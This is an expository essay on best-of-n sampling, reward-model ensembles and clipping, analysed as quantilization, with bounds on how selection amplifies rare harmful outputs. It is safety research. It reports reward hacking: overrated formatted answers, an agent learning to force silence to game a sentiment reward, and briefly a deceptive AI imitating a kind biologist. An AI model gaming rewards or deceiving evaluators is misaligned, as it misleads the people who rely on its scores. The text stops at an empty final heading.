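# Best-of-n sampling, ensemble minimums and reward clipping read as quantilization or pessimism

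## Selecting outputs with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second model scores the answers, and the highest-scoring one is returned. Because the scoring model makes mistakes, engineers also commonly limit their reliance on it by taking the lowest score from several scoring models or by capping the scores. Theorists have since matched these practices to ideas that come with theorems, mainly quantilization, from work on AI safety, and pessimism, from reinforcement learning on fixed data. The match is useful if the theorems' guarantees apply to the practices, which depends on whether the theorems' premises hold for real language models.

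### The base distribution and the reward model

A language model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. This is the base distribution, which papers also call the reference policy or base policy. Two draws from it usually differ, so we can choose between them.

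A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is meant to be higher for better responses. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data consists of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset, in which two models answered a question about who the South African president is. One named Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human annotator preferred that answer.

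The usual way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(w) and r(l) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(w) - r(l))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point gap gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Engineers often start from a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, as Liu and colleagues describe.

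The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. This does not affect best-of-n, which needs only the ranking. It matters more for a cap, which compares a score with a threshold set separately, and for a minimum over several reward models, which compares scores whose zero points may differ.

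Some newer reward models write out their judgements as text. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models, which lowers the risk that a language model learns to exploit the reward model. They are still learned models and make errors of their own.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Selection uses a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward, the quality the designer cares about. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a set of software tests as possible true rewards. Sometimes a program can run the real test during selection, in which case the two rewards coincide and extra candidates can only help. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues,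 2026) describes taking the best of several attempts as standard practice when such a verifier exists, with a majority vote as the other common choice.

Without a verifier, the quality of the selected response depends on how accurate the reward model is, and on which responses. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by its average squared error over responses drawn from the base distribution. This is a natural choice because typical responses are the ones people can collect and label, but it puts almost no weight on rare responses. If a reward model overrated a one-in-a-million response by ten points, its average squared error would rise by only 0.0001.

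### Best-of-n on one prompt

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses independently from the base distribution, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the prompt is "Pens cost $2 for three. How much do twelve pens cost?" The true reward is 1 for the right answer, $8, and 0 for any other answer. Four draws might look like this (the scores are invented).

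| Candidate | Answer | Presentation | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | bare number | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | $8 | two lines of working | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | $24 | bare number | 0 | −0.7 |
| D | $6 | headings, numbered steps, boxed result | 0 | 2.1 |

Best-of-4 returns D, which is wrong, although it would have returned the correct output, B, if it had stopped after three draws. The reward model ranks A, B and C sensibly, but its single mistaken score, for D, decides the outcome. This is a familiar kind of mistake, as Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note in *From Curiosity to Caution* that reward models tend to favour certain formatting and surface patterns that need not go with correct reasoning.

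More draws make this worse. If 5% of the base distribution consists of responses like D, wrong but scoring above everything else, best-of-n returns one of them whenever at least one is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With no change in the reward model's accuracy, that probability rises from 5% for one draw to 19% for four, 56% for sixteen and 96% for sixty-four.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect overoptimization. Past some point, pushing the proxy reward higher makes the true reward fall. They present it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many papers call it reward hacking. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n with a small Llama model peaked at 79.3%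 and then dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, found the same rise and fall with three base models, while the average proxy score of the selected response kept climbing.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the usual summary of best-of-n, that a larger n raises expected reward but requires more generation. The expected proxy reward always rises with n, except where ties leave it unchanged, but whether the expected true reward also rises is an empirical question.

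### Where best-of-n is in use

Developers use best-of-n to raise benchmark scores, to make training data and, increasingly, to run products. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and computation equal to 256 independent samples. Anthropic did not offer this in the deployed model at the time. In September 2025 it reported that a similar method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, from 77.2% to 82.0%. The model made several attempts, the software's visible tests filtered out patches that broke something, and an internal scoring model chose among the rest. The gain therefore came partly from the tests, which are an exact check, and partly from a learned score.

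Best-of-n can supply training examples. In one experiment, *C2* (2026) draws eight responses per prompt, uses a reward model to pick one, and fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on the picks. Huang and colleagues describe such algorithms as widespread in the post-training of frontier models. Best-of-n also suits companies that can only send prompts to someone else's model, since it needs no access to the model's parameters. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer adapting a third-party assistant with its own user feedback.

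Coding tools also use the name best-of-n, somewhat loosely. Since version 2.2, the code editor Cursor has used an automatic judge to recommend a winner when several agents finish the same task. A later Cursor command named best-of-n sends one task to several different models, so the candidates do not come from the single base distribution that theorems about best-of-n assume. According to the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, the user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex chooses among the responses, so selection need not involve a learned score.

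The method's popularity has some theoretical support. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that under mild conditions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, which is how often its answers beat a rival's in pairwise comparison. The choice of n matters a good deal, given how the curves above bend.

### Ways of relying less on the score

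An ensemble minimum scores each response with several reward models and keeps the lowest score. If a second reward model scored answer D at 0.3 and gave the other three the same scores as the first model, D's score would drop to 0.3 and B would be selected. Reward clipping lowers every score above a cap to the cap. With a cap of 1.5, B and D would tie, and the tie-breaking rule would determine whether the right or the wrong answer is selected.

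A quantilizer ranks responses from the base distribution by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-n instead samples n responses and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. Pessimism means choosing by a conservative estimate of reward that falls as uncertainty about the response rises.

### Density ratio and KL divergence

All these methods shift probability from some responses to others, and most of the theory starts from the size of the shift. The density ratio of a response is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution, so a ratio of 3 means selection made the response three times as likely.

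Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a dull one with base probability 0.6, a good one with probability 0.3, and a bad but overrated one with probability 0.1. The proxy reward ranks the dull response lowest and the overrated one highest. Best-of-4 returns the dull response only if all four draws are dull, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296. It avoids the overrated response only if no draw produces it, which has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. It therefore returns the good response with probability 0.6561 − 0.1296 = 0.5265 and the overrated one with probability 1 − 0.6561 = 0.3439.

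| Response | Base probability | After best-of-4 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.22 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.527 | 1.76 |
| Overrated | 0.1 | 0.344 | 3.44 |

The calculation uses only the base probabilities and the ranking. The sizes of the scores play no part.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses the whole table into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, with each response weighted by its probability after selection:

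$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y P_{\text{selected}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{selected}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

The dull response contributes −0.20, the good one 0.30 and the overrated one 0.42, so the KL divergence is 0.52 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A KL divergence of zero means that selection did not change the distribution of responses.

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the density ratio on a rare response is very large. Suppose a selection method raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a thousand and shrinks all the others in equal proportion. The density ratio of that response is 1,000, but the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats, roughly a ninetieth of the value for best-of-4 in the table.

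### Four tests for a guarantee

We can try the theorems on an example in which n is 64 and, on each prompt, harmful outputs have a total probability of one in a million under the base distribution. A harmful output might be working instructions for a weapon, or a command that wipes a customer's database. Nobody knows how the reward model scores it, and in the worst case it outscores every other output. An n of 64 is ordinary, since *C2* uses eight candidates and Anthropic's GPQA result used 256.

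A guarantee that someone could use in this situation has to pass four tests.

1. *Its premises can be checked.* The figure of one in a million is itself a premise. Ten thousand draws from the base distribution would contain no harmful output about 99% of the time, and the result would look much the same if the true figure were one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the general point: plain sampling cannot tell apart probabilities that lie far below one over the number of samples.

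2. *The bound says something at realistic n.* If true reward runs from 0 to 1, a theorem that the selected response falls short of the ideal by at most 3 is correct and of no use. Many bounds grow with n, so a bound that is informative for four candidates may be empty for sixty-four.

3. *It concerns the harm one fears.* A bound on average quality, or on KL divergence, can hold comfortably while one rare output becomes a thousand times more likely.

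4. *It survives repeated use.* Without any selection, a service that answers a billion requests at this rate would produce about a thousand harmful outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn of this gap between testing and deployment: a model can give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Any factor by which selection raises the rate for one response multiplies the expected total as well.

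## The bound that best-of-n shares with quantilizers

Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With 64 candidates, selection can therefore multiply the rate of harmful outputs by at most 64, however badly the reward model scores them. Quantilizers have the same kind of limit, which is the main reason for proposing them. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in 2015 and 2016 as a safer design for powerful AI agents. Taylor's bound on a quantilizer's expected cost applies in full to best-of-n, but the proof that no other strategy offers a better trade-off does not.

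### Taylor's definition

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, describes an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. If crashing the market makes the most money, an agent that always picks the most profitable action will crash it. Taylor's quantilizer instead samples from the top few per cent of a distribution of ordinary actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

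For a language model, the actions are responses, the goal is the proxy reward and the distribution of ordinary actions is the base distribution. Let P(y) be the base probability of a response y, and let A(y) be the total base probability of all responses that score higher. A q-quantilizer returns y with probability

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} P(y)/q & \text{if } A(y) + P(y) \le q, \\ (q - A(y))/q & \text{if } A(y) < q < A(y) + P(y), \\ 0 & \text{if } A(y) \ge q. \end{cases}$$

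The top line covers responses wholly inside the top fraction q, and the middle line covers a response that straddles the boundary. In the earlier example, the three responses have base probabilities of 0.6 (dull), 0.3 (good) and 0.1 (overrated). If q is 1/4, the overrated response fits inside the top quarter, so its probability becomes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Only half of the good response's probability fits, so its new probability is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and the dull response's is 0.

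Taylor's definition orders responses with equal scores arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead splits the probability at the cutoff among tied options in proportion to their base probabilities. The results below hold under either definition. At q = 1, a quantilizer matches the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it always returns the highest-scoring response that the base distribution can produce.

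### The bound on expected cost

A response wholly inside the top fraction has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. For a response on the boundary, q − A(y) is smaller than P(y), so the ratio is below 1/q. No response, then, becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides of Q(y) ≤ P(y)/q by c(y) and adding up over all responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y P(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[c].$$

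A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof works for every non-negative cost, so the designer does not have to know what the cost is, only trust that the base distribution rarely incurs it. If a wiped database costs $1 million and the base distribution produces the command that wipes it once in a million responses, the expected cost is $1 per response before selection and at most $64 with a 1/64-quantilizer.

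We can also define the cost as the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, as *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) does. If the reward model overrates responses by k on average over the base distribution, and never underrates any, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

Carey extends the result to reward models that can underrate responses by up to c. The guarantee then weakens by a further (1/q − 1)c, because underrated responses can cancel out overrated ones in the average while selection picks only the overrated ones. With q = 1/64 and c = 0.1, this extra term is 6.3, which makes the guarantee empty for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

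### Why no other strategy does better

Suppose we allow any method of selection, as long as no density ratio exceeds 1/q. Each response y can then have probability at most P(y)/q. To maximize expected proxy reward, we give the response with the highest proxy reward as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. At that point, the selected responses make up a fraction q of the base distribution, so the result is the q-quantilizer.

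A higher limit on the density ratio allows more proxy reward but makes the worst case worse. Let R be the largest density ratio of some strategy S, and suppose S reaches it on the response y\*. An adversary who can choose the cost function will put all the cost on y\*, setting c(y\*) = k/P(y\*) and zero elsewhere. The expected cost is then k under the base distribution and kR under S. By the inequality above, no cost function with the same base cost can give S a higher expected cost, so the worst case for S is exactly kR. Among all strategies whose largest ratio is R, the 1/R-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward.

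If a strategy can return something the base distribution never produces, its worst case has no limit. Carey points out that this rules out a guarantee for many methods that mix imitation with optimization. When actions form a continuum, any method that always picks a single action has no limit on its worst case, even if it chose that action partly for its closeness to human demonstrations. Text is discrete, but the problem is much the same in practice. If each token in a particular 200-token response has probability one half, the response has a base probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and a method that always returned it would have a density ratio of about 10⁶⁰.

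### The exact distribution of best-of-n

Best-of-n draws only from the base distribution, so it avoids this problem, and we can work out its density ratios exactly. We assume for now that no two responses tie and that each response is very improbable. The proxy quantile F of a response is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. A response with F = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the model would write.

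The proxy quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below F only if all n draws do, which has probability Fⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, and since the density for a single draw is 1 everywhere, the same expression is the density ratio:

$$\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y)}{P(y)} = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}.$$

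The density ratio rises with F and reaches n at F = 1. The cost proof for quantilizers uses only the cap on this ratio, so it also applies to best-of-n with q = 1/n and shows that expected cost is at most n times the base cost. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses the same derivation to write the expected score of best-of-n as an average of the scores at each quantile, weighted by n·Fⁿ⁻¹.

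Real responses have definite probabilities, and a short answer can come up several times among the n draws. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the exact formula for this case. Let p≤ be the probability that a base draw scores no higher than y, and p< the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y with probability p≤ⁿ and strictly lower with probability p<ⁿ. With no ties between different responses, the difference is the probability of returning y:

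$$P_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) = p_{\le}^{\,n} - p_{<}^{\,n} = P(y)\; p_{\le}^{\,n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_{<}}{p_{\le}}\right)^{i-1}.$$

The factor p≤ⁿ⁻¹ is small for responses that many others beat. The sum corrects for repeated draws of the same response and lies between 1 and n. It is 1 for the worst response, which best-of-n returns only if all n draws produce it. It is close to n for a good response with a very small probability, and the formula then reduces to the simpler one. For the three responses above, the exact formula gives the same best-of-4 figures as before, which we can compare with those of the quantilizer with the same cap of 4.

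| Response | Base probability | Density ratio, best-of-4 | Density ratio, 1/4-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Good | 0.3 | 1.76 | 2 |
| Overrated | 0.1 | 3.44 | 4 |

The cap has a much shorter proof. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n·P(y). This proof doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds with ties and for any rule for choosing among the n candidates, including one that an adversary designed. Replacing the reward model with an ensemble minimum, a clipped reward or a much worse reward model therefore leaves the cap at n.

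### Best-of-64 against the 1/64-quantilizer

The two methods share a cap but spread probability differently below it.

| Proxy quantile | Density ratio, best-of-64 | Density ratio, 1/64-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 64 |
| 0.98 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |

The quantilizer returns only outputs in the top 1/64 and treats them all alike. Best-of-64 favours outputs at the very top of that range but sometimes returns one below it. About 63% of its outputs lie in the top 1/64 and 87% in the top 1/32. The mean proxy quantile is n/(n+1) ≈ 0.985 for best-of-64 and 1 − q/2 ≈ 0.992 for the quantilizer.

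This loss in quality is small, but the difference is larger if we hold quality fixed and compare the caps. A quantilizer with q = 2/65 has the same mean quantile as best-of-64, and its largest density ratio is 32.5. By this measure, best-of-n has about twice the worst-case risk necessary for its quality. The difference is smaller if the scores have a long upper tail. With exponentially distributed scores, a quantilizer needs a cap of about 42 to match the expected score of best-of-64.

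The difference also affects the guarantee for true reward. Suppose the proxy reward of a response is its proxy quantile, and the reward model overrates responses by 0.005 on average and never underrates them. A q-quantilizer then guarantees an expected true reward of 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q, which peaks at 0.90 with q = 0.1. Best-of-n guarantees n/(n+1) − 0.005n, which peaks at 0.86 with n = 13 and falls to 0.66 by n = 64. Both peaks are far above the 0.495 that a single draw guarantees. The calculation requires a trustworthy value for the average overrating.

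### Harmful outputs at one in a million

In the running example, harmful outputs have a total base probability of one in a million on each prompt, so best-of-64 returns a harmful output with probability at most 64 in a million. If the reward model ranks harmful outputs above all others, best-of-64 nearly reaches this bound, returning a harmful output 63.998 times in a million. The 1/64-quantilizer returns one 64 times in a million, so it is no safer in this case. Over a billion requests, either method would raise the expected number of harmful outputs from 1,000 to about 64,000.

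The reward model may rank harmful outputs lower. If they are at a proxy quantile of 0.94, best-of-64 leaves their rate roughly unchanged. At 0.90 it makes them about twelve times rarer, and at the median it almost eliminates them. The factor of 64 is an upper limit that holds even if we don't know how the reward model scores these outputs. The limit is meaningful at a realistic n, but the resulting rate is only as reliable as the one-in-a-million figure it multiplies.

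The factors multiply when developers select in stages. Sessa and colleagues train a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have returned, so it doesn't have to generate n candidates for every request. Applying best-of-n to the results of best-of-n is the same as best-of-n², so they can start with n = 2 and repeat. Google DeepMind used a version of this method to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models. Ten exact rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. If a company then ran best-of-64 on the trained model with the same reward model, the cap relative to the original model would be 65,536, and a harm that started at one in a million could reach about 6%. A trained model only approximates the best-of-n distribution, so its density ratios aren't guaranteed to stay below the cap.

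### Building a quantilizer

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. This is fair for an agent acting in the world, since nobody has a ready-made distribution of ordinary human actions. But a language model supplies a distribution we can sample, so it is not difficult to build a quantilizer on top of one. We draw a large sample of responses to the prompt, score them, and find the threshold that only a fraction q of them exceed. Then we draw fresh responses until one scores above the threshold, and return that one.

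This second stage is a simple form of rejection sampling. For q = 1/64 it takes 64 draws on average, the same as best-of-64, but the number varies, and a little under 1% of requests would need more than 300. Sriraman and Block use the technique more generally in their proofs. They cap a target policy's density ratio at a chosen value and spread the lost probability over responses still below the cap. Approximate rejection sampling can then draw from the resulting policy.

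Estimating the threshold is the harder part, because scores range differently for each prompt, so each needs its own threshold, and the estimate is noisy unless the sample is large. Of 640 draws, only about ten will be in the top 1/64. If the threshold is set at the tenth-highest score, the share of the base distribution above it will typically differ from 1/64 by about a third. Averaged over such estimates, the largest density ratio is 71 instead of 64.

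We can avoid the threshold by drawing 640 responses and returning one of the top ten at random. On average, a response y appears 640·P(y) times in the sample, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the probability of returning y is at most 64·P(y), the same cap as before. The mean proxy quantile is 0.991, nearly that of the true quantilizer, but each answer takes ten times as much generation as with best-of-64. Best-of-64 is the member of this family that needs the least generation, since it draws 64 responses and returns the top one. Clipping the proxy reward at a suitable threshold is another way to quantilize.

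Carey instead trained neural networks to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, moving a one-legged robot and playing video pinball. Each task had a proxy reward that differed from the true one. Reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy exploited the difference in every task, and these quantilizers obtained more true reward than they did. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation with the robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks. The networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution, so the theorem did not strictly cover them.

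### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

People who discuss AI safety online have noticed the resemblance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes a naive way to quantilize, which is to sample repeatedly from a generative model and return the top output. A reply in another forum discussion recommends the threshold method but adds that taking the best of N samples is simpler and almost as good. Academic papers do not always make the connection, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* treats best-of-k and quantilization as separate decision rules.

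"Almost as good" seems like the right description of the quantiles above, if we accept comparing methods with the same cap.

The cap on best-of-n follows from counting draws, without any theory of quantilizers. The theory's contribution is the optimality theorem, which supports a method other than best-of-n.

A reply in the same forum discussion notes that best-of-n and KL-constrained training each satisfy an optimality criterion. KL-constrained training adjusts a model to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each response y a probability proportional to P(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Sessa and colleagues show that if the reward is log F, where F is the proxy quantile, and β is 1/(n − 1), the exponential becomes Fⁿ⁻¹ and the solution is the best-of-n distribution, apart from the correction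 for repeated draws. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n is also essentially optimal in win rate for a given KL divergence. The forum reply adds that standard training algorithms have difficulty reaching the ideal solution in practice.

These criteria limit an average, which can stay low even if a rare output is very harmful, while Taylor's criterion limits the largest density ratio. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n's implicit reward resists reward hacking better than an ordinary reward, because it depends only on rank and penalizes bad responses more strongly than it favours excellent ones. That may hold for typical errors, but an overrated response at the top of the ranking still becomes up to n times as likely.

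*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing is probably not worth the computation. Picking from the top 1/64 is six bits of selection (64 = 2⁶), and each further bit doubles the number of draws. The post also argues that whatever makes a quantilizer more capable than the underlying model makes it more dangerous to the same degree. One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of systems, rather than to make generative models safer, and that this applies when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild filtering. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to save computation, which is close to what Sessa and colleagues do.

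All these factors depend on which starting distribution they are measured from. In a short forum note, *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggests treating a language model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer over human text. The prompt restricts the model to a small part of what people write, so q is the probability that a human would have written that prompt. Carey concludes that the guarantee is very weak because this probability is usually tiny. When measured from human text, best-of-n multiplies a factor of 1/q that is already very large.

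## When the quantilizer bound fails for language models

Best-of-64 makes no response more than 64 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but this keeps harm rare only if harm was very rare to begin with. For a language model, the safety argument can fail if the reward model omits benefits as well as costs, the base distribution is unsafe, its rate of harm is unknown, or an agent makes hundreds of selections in a row. The 64-fold limit still holds for each selection, but we may be able to infer very little from it about total harm.

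### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, the true reward is the sum of an explicit reward U, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden reward I, which the designer left out. The agent also has a distribution D of human demonstrations, which serves as the base distribution. Nobody knows I, but its average over the demonstrations is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to state a requirement but will mostly respect it when demonstrating the task. Carey judges a strategy S by its expected true reward under the worst hidden reward that meets this condition:

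$$\max_S \;\min_{I:\ \mathbb{E}_D[I]\,\ge\,-k}\; \mathbb{E}_S[U + I].$$

The best strategy depends on how far the hidden reward can go in each direction.

| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer with a suitable q | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)c |
| Never below −c | Imitation or pure optimization | The larger of E_D[U] − k and max U − c |
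| No limit either way | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

If the hidden reward has only a lower limit, no response can lose more than c, so neither can always taking the top-scoring one. Imitating the demonstrations loses at most k on average. For any strategy in between, an adversary can place hidden losses on the responses the strategy picks more often and a large hidden benefit on one it picks less often. The strategy's guarantee is then at best a weighted average of the other two, so quantilizing cannot beat the better of them.

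If the hidden reward is unbounded in both directions, a quantilizer has no guarantee, as the earlier example with three responses shows. Let the hidden reward be a/0.6 for the dull response, zero for the good one and −a/0.1 for the overrated one. The average over the base distribution is a − a = 0, so the demonstrations look harmless whatever the value of a. Best-of-4 returns the dull response 0.22 times as often as the base distribution does and the overrated one 3.44 times as often. Its expected hidden reward is therefore −3.22a, compared with −4a for the 1/4-quantilizer. Both losses grow in proportion to a, which can be arbitrarily large.

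The dull response might be an agent asking, "Are you sure you want to delete these files?" A reward model could easily give this question a low score for being unhelpful. Selection would then remove one of the base model's safeguards, which nobody had listed as a benefit.

We can recover a guarantee by counting the error as zero wherever the reward model underrates a response. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then at least its expected proxy reward minus n times the average overrating. But the designer now has to know the average overrating (*a* in the example), and can't infer it from a net average error of zero. Knowing it is even harder with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no fixed zero.

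This problem mostly doesn't arise in the running example, because wiping a database is purely harmful. It is more serious for an agent whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in this case. If great benefits and great harms roughly cancel out in the base distribution, selection may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

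### Carey's experiments

Carey's three simulated tasks differ in whether the hidden reward has an upper limit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Speed in reaching the goal | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Distance and time upright | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
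| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand, Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper data in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. The imitator was trained on all these runs, and the quantilizers were trained only on the top-scoring ones.

The theory gives quantilizers a useful guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only environment whose hidden reward is never positive, yet they did best in Hopper. The theorem concerns the worst case, so this result doesn't contradict it. A quantilizer improves on imitation when demonstrations with a high proxy reward also tend to have a high true reward, and Carey reports that this was so in Hopper. The amount of data may have mattered too. The top 1% of the demonstrations is 38 runs in Hopper but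 only about four games in Video Pinball, which is very little for a neural network to learn from.

Quantilization outperforms the reinforcement learning agents on these tasks, but it does not outperform plain imitation in Mountain Car or Video Pinball, although the paper's abstract states that it outperforms the baselines. I take the experiments as evidence that limited optimization can beat unlimited optimization of a bad proxy, not as a test of the bound.

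### An unsafe base distribution

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that we could sample many times without getting a bad output. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn points out that nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a model trained on human text, with a prompt that asks how a good person would do the task, but the model may write as someone who wrongly believes they are good.

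Jermyn thinks asking for more ability makes this worse. A prompt for an exceptional biologist may produce one whose well-meant invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best moves the output further from what ordinary people would write, towards the work of biologists more capable than any alive today. It may also favour the output of a deceptive AI imitating a brilliant and kind biologist. A reward model that scores only the text could give that output the top score, and best-of-64 would then make it up to 64 times as likely.

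Conditioning on a prompt weakens the bound if we measure from human text, as Carey observes in *RyanCarey's Shortform*. Suppose one human document in a billion opens the way a given prompt does. Conditioning on that prompt can make a harmful text up to a billion times as likely, and best-of-64 can add another factor of 64. Text that appears in one human document in a trillion could then make up 6.4% of the answers. We can avoid the prompt's factor by measuring from the model's distribution given the prompt, but then we can't rely on the safety of human text in general and need to know the rate of harm for the prompts people actually send.

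One commenter on Jermyn's post agreed that the base distribution is the main problem and expected the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter little by comparison. Another suggested asking only for fairly good work and training the model on its own outputs, so that what counts as fairly good improves over time. Jermyn objected that a gradual path could still lead from median human performance to a dangerous model. The density ratios also multiply from one round of training to the next, which is another reason to doubt the proposal.

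Safe training data would not be enough either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) distinguish the human demonstrators from the model that imitates them. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the humans would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, best-of-64 can return it about 6% of the time, and the density ratio relative to the humans is infinite because their probability of taking it is zero.

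Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for an idealized imitator that uses every computable explanation of its data and gives the most weight to the simplest. After a simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played a student and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, under a limit on its total KL divergence from the same Mixtral model. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts in 88.7% of comparisons. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not force empty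 replies, but it used almost all of the limit to move towards silence, with moderate success. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, this would be a small departure from real conversations only if the teacher kept silent like this in roughly one in 22,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues find that implausible.

This experiment used reinforcement learning with a limit on an average, so it did not test best-of-n directly. But the weakness was in the base model, and best-of-n samples from the same kind of model.

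Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans would give it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. Its probability for an action is very unlikely to exceed the humans' own, so a 64-fold limit relative to this imitator would also hold relative to the humans, which is what a quantilizer needs. Cohen and colleagues did not have a practical way to build one.

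### Measuring a one-in-a-million rate

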